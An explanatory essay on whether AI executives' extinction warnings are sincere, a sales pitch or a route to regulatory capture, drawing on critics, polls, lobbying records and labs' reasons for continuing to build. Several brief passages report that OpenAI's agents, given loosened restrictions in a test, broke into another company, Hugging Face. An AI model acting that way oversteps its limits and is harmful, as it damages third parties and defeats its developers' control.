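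Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* recalls a similar argument about social media. Many people believed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used Facebook to bring about Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that this alarm supported Facebook's sales pitch, presumably because advertisers would want a tool that can change minds on that scale. Brian Merchant made much the same argument about OpenAI in the Los Angeles Times, writing that a company selling fearsome power need not worry about scaring off customers.

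Richard Seymour applied Vinsel's word to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He does not doubt that the two men are sincere, but he argues that their fear makes the companies look powerful and justifies the race, on the grounds that conscientious people must build AI before unscrupulous ones do. He also thinks the fear is unfounded, because a language model is a fixed mathematical function that runs when somebody uses it and has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. In his view, researchers may use "goal" as shorthand for what a model regularly does, but they are wrong to treat it as a real cause that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on.

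Seymour needs that argument because a warning is criti-hype only if its claims are inflated, and calling it criti-hype cannot show that they are. Much of the danger would also remain even if his argument about goals were right. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his view of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had connected the agents to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so he thinks they did not rebel but did what people had set them up to do. That may be right, but OpenAI had not meant them to break into another company, and a program without an inner life can still do serious harm that its makers did not intend.

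Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a charge that is harder to rebut, that a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He is replying to Coxon, who had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. OpenAI and Anthropic are contemplating trillion-dollar share offerings, and investors who pay such prices need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He calls the doomsday talk part of the sale, "intentional or not". A warning could therefore be true and sincerely meant and still raise the price of the shares.

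Serazio accuses nobody of lying, but his argument predicts very little. An accurate warning about a dangerous technology would also sound impressive, so listeners have no reason to think the danger is smaller because the warning might be good for business. They can still reasonably ask whether such warnings bring in money.

The critics' evidence that the warnings attract investment is mostly that the two coincide. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) see no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. They acknowledge that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both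 attracted the money and made people worry. Their objection is a good one, although Uuk is not neutral, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

An experimenter could test the claim by showing software buyers the same product description with and without a warning. Studying share prices would be harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet listed on a stock exchange and the effect of a warning released with a new model is hard to separate from the effect of other news about the model.

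Critics disagree about what the commercial motive is. Serazio's theory is that frightening talk attracts capital, while Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a suspicion that the companies want an excuse to slow down and spend less on a race none of them can win. Because a commercial motive can be found for almost anything an executive might say, finding one isn't much evidence that the warnings are insincere.

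Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who thinks the extinction scenarios owe more to science fiction than to science, focuses more on individual psychology. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he describes people who start with mild statements about AI's dangers, get attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. They then keep going because of commitment and consistency bias, the feeling that one must stick to what one has already said. Ng adds that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to interest investors, and that a company can present itself as a saviour by promising that its own AI, unlike its competitors', will be safe.

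Ng's account shows how someone might come to exaggerate without lying, but it applies equally well to optimists. An entrepreneur who wins applause and funding by saying that AI is safe has the same reasons to say it more forcefully the next time. Ng concedes that any one person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually prefers to argue about policies.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in October 2026 on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that many debates about AI are hard to resolve, but that the stories that the warnings are a plot to boost the companies' stock are "clearly false".

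Alexander first argues that experts outside the big companies are as concerned as those inside. He cites AI Impacts' latest survey, whose respondents he describes as mostly academics, as well as Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom, he says, was affiliated with a major AI company. Bengio was a professor in Montreal, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023, as Alexander himself mentions a few lines earlier. This mistake barely weakens his argument, because Hinton would hardly have needed to leave Google to speak freely if such warnings were good for its business.

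The surveys also do not separate frontier-lab staff from everyone else, so nobody knows whether outsiders are "just as concerned." But Alexander needs only a weaker claim. Hundreds of researchers with no share in these companies report a similar fear, so an executive's fear can be explained without a commercial motive. AI Impacts was already getting similar answers in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so it is unlikely that the professors simply believed the companies' hype, as a follower of Vinsel might argue.

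Alexander next argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. The writer Mark O'Connell's account is useful here because the warnings never convinced him. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) remembers spending months, just over a decade ago, with people who believed that AI would probably wipe out humanity unless somebody put very specific safeguards in place. Many of them worked in the field when AI was "basically an abstract notion". He has no reason to flatter Anthropic, which he says owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors.

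So the companies did not invent the fear to sell a product, but people can find a use for a belief long after they acquire it. In June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Some people call this a joke, but either way, he could evidently hold both thoughts at once. A chief executive may still believe what he believed in 2015 while his communications staff advise him on when to say it and to whom.

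Altman has varied the message with the audience. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts his 2015 blog post with his appearance before Congress in 2023, when he listed privacy, disinformation, cybersecurity and other concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction later the same month. If he were using extinction as a sales line, he would hardly have dropped it on such a public occasion. But if he thought it the greatest danger, he might have been expected to mention it to people who could regulate him.

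Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that the danger is equally real whether or not talking about it makes money. They are right about that. Motives matter only to listeners who cannot judge the technical arguments and have to decide whom to trust, which describes most people.

Finally, Alexander thinks the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) had already mocked the idea in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, where he imagines a salesman from the Cursed Microwave company, whose product cooks food perfectly but leaves the customer's family paralysed and unable to work. The joke isn't quite fair to the theory, because a family can avoid the harm by not buying the microwave. Superintelligence would kill subscribers and non-subscribers alike, so a business gains no safety by cancelling its account with Anthropic.

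The warnings seem to hurt the companies more in politics. Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* collects figures from the period after Coxon's resignation. In one poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. In another, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had about six members of Congress come through a single meeting with urgent questions. Public hostility on that scale is dangerous for companies that need permission to build data centres. As a sales strategy, the warnings would make sense only if they brought in enough extra business to make up for this, or if the resulting regulation suited the companies, which is the lobbying charge.

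### What would tell a sales pitch from a fear?

The blunt version of the sales hypothesis is that executives don't much believe the warnings and use them to promote their products. The sincerity hypothesis is that executives believe the warnings, whether or not the warnings also help sales. The two hypotheses predict different behavior from people in and around the companies.

| Evidence | If the warnings are a sales device | If the speakers mean them |
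|---|---|---|
| Former staff | They lose interest once they have nothing to sell | They go on warning, often more bluntly |
| Private talk | Calmer than the public statements | At least as worried as the public statements |
| Forfeited equity | Nobody gives up shares in order to warn | A few people do |
| Investor disclosures | Danger appears as proof of the product's power | Danger appears as a threat to the business and to everybody else |
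| Product advertising | Adverts hint at fearsome power | No clear prediction, since a frightened company would also want cheerful adverts |

Forfeited equity and private conversations are the best evidence for deciding between the two hypotheses. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said that it would not enforce such promises, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares at an expensive time. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many employees of frontier labs to become very rich within months as their companies go public.

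People who resign may gain an audience, a reputation for integrity and perhaps a job at a non-profit that raises money to fight the danger. Few would give up millions of dollars for these if they thought the danger was nonsense. But thousands of their colleagues stayed, and staying doesn't show whether they believe the warnings, because believers and cynics alike might wait for their shares to vest.

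Former staff who keep warning are weaker evidence, because they give up less by speaking out, but there are quite a few of them. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that works on alignment, and later put the chance of doom at 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. No one has counted the people who left without saying anything, so we can't tell how typical these cases are.

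What executives say in private is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say in public. Coxon reported that they are more frightened in private, and he had already given up his shares when he said so. Zvi writes that the companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. A firm that wanted to use the fear as advertising would presumably encourage such talk. Seymour, by contrast, calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned", although the figure in it was a personal estimate. Zvi's observation is weaker evidence in 2026, because American securities law restricts promotional talk before a share offering, and a cautious lawyer would tell employees to keep quiet about many subjects.

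An older episode avoids that complication. According to a New Yorker account that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as a policy and ethics adviser in 2017. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert an arms race by building a coalition of AI labs. He recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's memory is accurate, Brockman saw the danger as an obstacle to raising money and had not thought of using it as a pitch. This is one man's recollection, however, and people at OpenAI were already quarrelling about safety at the time.

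Investor disclosures are weak evidence of what a company's executives believe. Anthropic has reportedly warned prospective investors in its planned share offering that AI could cause human extinction. It filed its first draft confidentially, so second-hand accounts of the wording deserve some caution. A company selling shares to the American public must list the risks that could matter to buyers, and shareholders may sue if it leaves one out. They have much less reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialises. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to include the warning, whatever its executives believe. Leaving it out would have been stronger evidence of their views, given how often Amodei talks about catastrophe.

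Product advertising counts a little against the blunt version of the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch. Mother Jones' *How chatbot ads distort reality* (2026) describes a series of ChatGPT commercials in which a man cooks pasta for a date, another strains to do a pull-up, and two teenagers try to fix their father's truck. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Google withdrew an advert in which a father asks its chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter, because viewers disliked it so strongly. A marketing department this sensitive to public distaste seems unlikely to have chosen to promote its products with warnings of human extinction.

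All this is consistent with Serazio's argument, because he thinks the adverts make AI seem homely while the warnings make it seem powerful. He also thinks the speakers are sincere, so evidence of their sincerity can't count against him. Only evidence that the warnings drive away more money than they attract would weaken his argument.

### Two models held back

Companies can also back up a warning by refusing to release a product. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It published a much smaller version and withheld the full one, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, it had set up a for-profit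 arm and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft.

The timing fits the theory that the warnings were a sales pitch, and GPT-2 got more attention than an ordinary research model would have. But the idea that OpenAI's staff were pretending is hard to reconcile with Alexander's account of the company in those years, in which Amodei constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. The lack of misuse doesn't prove bad faith either, since sensible people take precautions against things that turn out not to happen. GPT-2 is still only weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI wasn't selling the model and gave up almost nothing by delaying its release.

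Anthropic had more to lose in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It gave up revenue from everyone else who would have paid for its most capable model. Anthropic said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, and that the selected organisations could use it to repair their systems first. Outsiders could check part of the claim, because a program's owner can confirm that a flaw exists before fixing it. But restricting access can increase demand, and the first organisations to get access included large companies of the kind Anthropic wants as customers.

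In both cases the company was worried about misuse, so neither decision shows much about whether its leaders fear extinction. Each company also announced what it was holding back, so the restraint brought publicity as well as any losses. Quietly shelving a finished model would be much stronger evidence that a lab believed its own warnings, but outsiders would seldom hear about it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

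Some critics argue that the warnings also help the companies by distracting politicians, who worry about superintelligence while nobody makes the companies answer for what AI is already doing. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* made the same complaint again after Coxon's resignation. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that people who build regulation around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. The linguist Emily Bender objects to the press treating industry insiders as the experts, whether boosters or doomers, and putting their critics in a "sceptics box".

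These critics describe different harms. Seymour says that employers can use the prospect of automation to hold down wages even where machines cannot yet do the work, and that data centres use enormous amounts of water and energy. Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that overstating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. If he is right, exaggerated fear could do direct harm by making people trust AI too much, though ordinary advertising could do the same.

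Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether frightening news about AI makes people care less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential risk. A second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each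 outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

Reading about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

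One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points instead. The published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Any distraction effect in individual readers is probably small.

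That is decent evidence against one version of the charge, but five headlines are far less exposure than three years of coverage. Participants can also give high ratings to every danger on a list, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly accepts that the experiments weigh against simple distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and the choice of experts.

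Talk of extinction may not even distract people very effectively. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper was written before Coxon's post. After the post, according to a pollster Zvi quotes, voters' attention to AI grew as much in a week as it had in the previous year, so the paper's claim about extinction messages may be out of date.

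Governments have spent time on existential risk. It came up in Downing Street and the White House before Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yet the European Union passed its AI Act the following year, and many of its rules concern present-day uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators might have done more about such uses if nobody had mentioned extinction, but that is hard to establish either way. Altman didn't mention extinction when he testified before Congress, which is some evidence against the view that the companies planned the distraction.

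## Are the warnings a bid for favourable regulation?

AI companies can also profit if fear of AI leads to favourable regulation. If politicians decide that AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may restrict it to a few firms they trust, and the firms that gave the warning can hope to be among them. Astral Codex Ten calls this the most popular cynical explanation for the warnings. Economists call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates, usually at the expense of rivals or the public. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still favour the remedy that suits his company, so the best evidence is what the companies have lobbied for.

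### How a safety law can protect a large company

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in testing, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $20 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $100 million pays 20 per cent, which could ruin it. If the large company keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, it needs $100 million in new sales to recover its own $20 million. That equals the start-up's entire revenue, so the large company profits from the law only if the law ruins several such rivals or stops new ones from starting.

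The start-up would pay nothing if the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A company that had just passed the threshold would pay the largest share of its revenue, about 4 per cent. A large company that wanted to keep newcomers out would normally oppose the exemption.

Licences bring delay as well as expense, and a rich company can wait longer for approval than one that must launch a product to survive. Limits on open models can shut a rival out altogether. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. If a law required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a dangerous model, a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply, but one that had published the weights could not.

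### Who makes the charge

Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that fear of human extinction had given their lobbyists a weapon. The same month, Yann LeCun publicly accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture regulation of the industry. LeCun worked at the time for Meta, which was giving its models away, so he had a commercial interest too. He has kept to this view. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will control what information people see.

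The best-known exchange began with a speech by an Anthropic co-founder, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that AI really is a "mysterious creature" and that he was "deeply afraid". His request was modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. One passage could support the suspicion that he was seeking favourable regulation, since he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that people should have policy ideas ready for one.

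David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reports.

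A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the Californian law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that Anthropic would be foolish to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them are its customers. This second argument is weaker, because the charge is about start-ups that compete with Anthropic by training their own models, rather than customers that build apps on Claude.

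Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his post. He said a regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, where models would wait for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Kahn accepts that large firms find it easier to comply, as restaurant chains do with food-safety rules, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. His comparison works better for rules of conduct than for a system that requires a permit for each new model.

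### What the companies lobbied for

If Sacks is right, the companies that talk most about danger should be asking for expensive rules with few exemptions. Four American cases allow a comparison.

| Measure | Position of small firms | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | Outside it unless they build the very largest models, such as those costing over $100 million | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed |
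| SB 53, California (2025) | Exempt from the main duties below $500 million in revenue | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| OpenAI's proposal for national rules (2026) | Exempt unless they work at the frontier | Had already called for a national standard | Proposed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | No new duties as developers | Endorsed in August | Endorsed on the day of signing |

OpenAI took two positions on regulation in 2023 that are hard to reconcile. In May Altman told American senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models, though without holding back start-ups or open-source developers. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act, a threat he withdrew within days. Time magazine then revealed that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself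 a high-risk system, a label that would have brought stricter duties. The final Act does not exempt small firms, but it gives them simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, and it relaxes some duties for open models. Licensing is the kind of regulation that people worried about regulatory capture fear most, but a company seeking protection from small rivals would have had little reason to lobby for a narrower European law.

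SB 1047 would have required safety testing of the most expensive models. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. Anthropic had influenced the amendments, which removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic probably would not have asked legislators to drop the agency if it had wanted a regulator it could dominate. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it although he owned an AI company. Newsom vetoed it.

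Its successor, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and other frontier labs already followed. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and would require more from a less careful large rival. That gives Anthropic an advantage over such a rival, but it does nothing to keep out start-ups. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", so the exemption for smaller developers also protected its reputation.

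The exemption may also be less generous than it looks. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them. A start-up's investors may expect it to pass the $500 million threshold, and few companies below it can afford to train a frontier model. But if there are no small frontier developers, the law cannot drive any out of the market.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that OpenAI lobbied against the bill, while *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) reports that the company did not publicly oppose it. A letter to Newsom partly explains how both could be true. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Lehane (2025),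 asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had promised to sign the code and already had a federal agreement. Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers from requirements that larger companies were "in a better position to bear". The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters.

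In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to strengthen their security. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs of such measures could become a "moat" against newcomers, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs a year earlier, when it still wanted less state regulation.

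*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on 9 September for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, which would include OpenAI and its largest rivals. Lehane did not want them used as an indirect way to restrict open models. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although Fortune (2025) reported when Newsom signed it that OpenAI did not endorse it.

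Lehane endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in the same post, after both had passed the legislature. Newsom signed them within hours. SB 813 sets up a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Neither requires developers to be audited, so small developers need no exemption, though auditing firms will have new rules to follow. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the bills so late. Coxon posted his warning only the day before, which counts against the idea that it produced these laws.

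### The rival political funds

AI industry donors funded opposing super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Stan (2026) describes the two networks in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

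Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's policy group, on condition that none of it goes towards electing candidates. The condition matters less than it seems, because the gift frees other donors' money for campaigning. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many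 OpenAI employees objected.

Some of the industry's richest people spent heavily to defeat a legislator who helped write a safety law whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry is united in asking for regulation. Brockman's donations were personal, but he is OpenAI's president, and lawmakers who heard Lehane call for mandatory rules could reasonably wonder which of the two spoke for the company.

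### How companies get the rules they want

Companies can capture a regulator without buying anyone's vote. AI changes quickly, and officials know less about it than the companies do, so they ask the companies for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the firms supplying this expertise have an interest in what officials decide.

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems politicians take up, as a way companies shape policy, and 13 named direct advocacy. Others described companies funding academic research or controlling information. A warning about extinction can set an agenda, but the experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks fears too much regulation.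 *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that protect them from competitors in recent decades.

The more plausible danger is that companies help to write moderate state laws and then ask Congress to make them the upper limit. Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes a reporter who expects the industry to resist a federal law less if it is modelled on them. Despite the companies' involvement, the state laws still impose real obligations, such as the annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

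The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that leaves out most small firms. Its first version would also have stopped states from adding their own obligations on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

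### A verdict on each company

Sacks's accusation fits Anthropic poorly, because the company has mostly supported rules that bind itself and spare start-ups. The accusation is more plausible when it comes to foreign rivals. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that Public First Action campaigns for export controls on AI chips, which Amodei also wants. These controls hurt chip makers, as well as Chinese developers, some of whom give away models that compete with Claude. But someone who feared an authoritarian government with advanced AI would also ask for them. Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which is some evidence that the fear is real.

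Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and neither seems to be using fear to obtain regulation. Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier, so Google's lobbying went against his warning rather than exploiting it. Musk's support for SB 1047 matches what he had asked for since 2014. But he has also spent far more on elections than both AI networks together, including roughly $224 million for Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Donald Trump, the party's leader, resists almost anything that might slow the industry.

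OpenAI's record is the hardest to interpret. Apart from Altman's request for a licensing agency in 2023, it mostly sought lighter or more convenient rules until 2026, which is closer to the capture that Wei's experts feared than to the kind Sacks describes. Lehane says the company reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. It also had a serious accident to answer for, and the public increasingly wanted regulation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that federal oversight was still largely voluntary in December. OpenAI was therefore not yet subject to the mandatory national rules it requested. If it supports Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, it will accept that states can impose stricter rules than those it helped write.

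## If they are afraid, why do they keep building it?

Amodei asks Congress for rules that would slow his company down, and meanwhile the company trains some of the most capable models in the world. He puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent. A September 2026 article carried by NDTV gives three main reasons people with such fears carry on. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without working on it, or that a less careful rival would otherwise build it first. The writer suspects that the third reason matters most, and simple arithmetic can test it.

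### Benefits worth a risk

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He also hopes it will end poverty, and Musk talks of a "universal high income". Anyone who expects benefits this large can believe that AI carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and still think the risk worth taking, much as a dying patient may choose a dangerous operation.

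The patient decides only for herself, though, while an AI company takes the risk for everybody. The article on NDTV argues that such a decision should be made more democratically. The patient also can't wait, whereas developers could build the same thing later. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence could end all death on arrival. A year's delay would then mean about 60 million more deaths, but if the extra year's work lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would prevent about 80 million on average. Delay would be the better choice even on that extravagant assumption, unless another year made AI hardly any safer. The argument from benefits therefore depends on how much people could learn in the extra time.

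In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". thezvi, who quotes the essay at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, the benefits justify building AI carefully, but a developer still has to explain why he can't wait until he knows how to make the risks that small.

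### Learning by building

Anthropic said in its 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety" that it needed to do safety research on frontier models because some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing each model, learning from its problems and fixing them in the next one. The NDTV article compares the general idea to spaceflight, since engineers can study a spacecraft's safety on the ground but can't fully test it there. It compares OpenAI's version to walking as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like.

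This reason has some merit. Wiener and Good could think about learning machines in the 1960s, but they couldn't watch a thousand agents message each other and plan a break-in. Still, needing to study a dangerous model doesn't justify selling it, or training the next one before anyone has understood it. People can also learn from mistakes only if they survive them, and Hubinger and Coxon fear a mistake that nobody would survive.

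A company that built models chiefly to study their dangers would presumably put many of its people on that work. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related jobs, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A hundred people is just under 2 per cent of the staff Anthropic had in July. Anthropic already had safety teams, so these moves don't show its whole effort, but it evidently had room to do more.

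### A less careful rival

The third reason, which is older than most of the companies, is the belief that someone will build AI anyway, so it matters who does. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email that later came out in a lawsuit between them, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Anthropic makes a similar case in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier, and it calls this strategy a "calculated bet".

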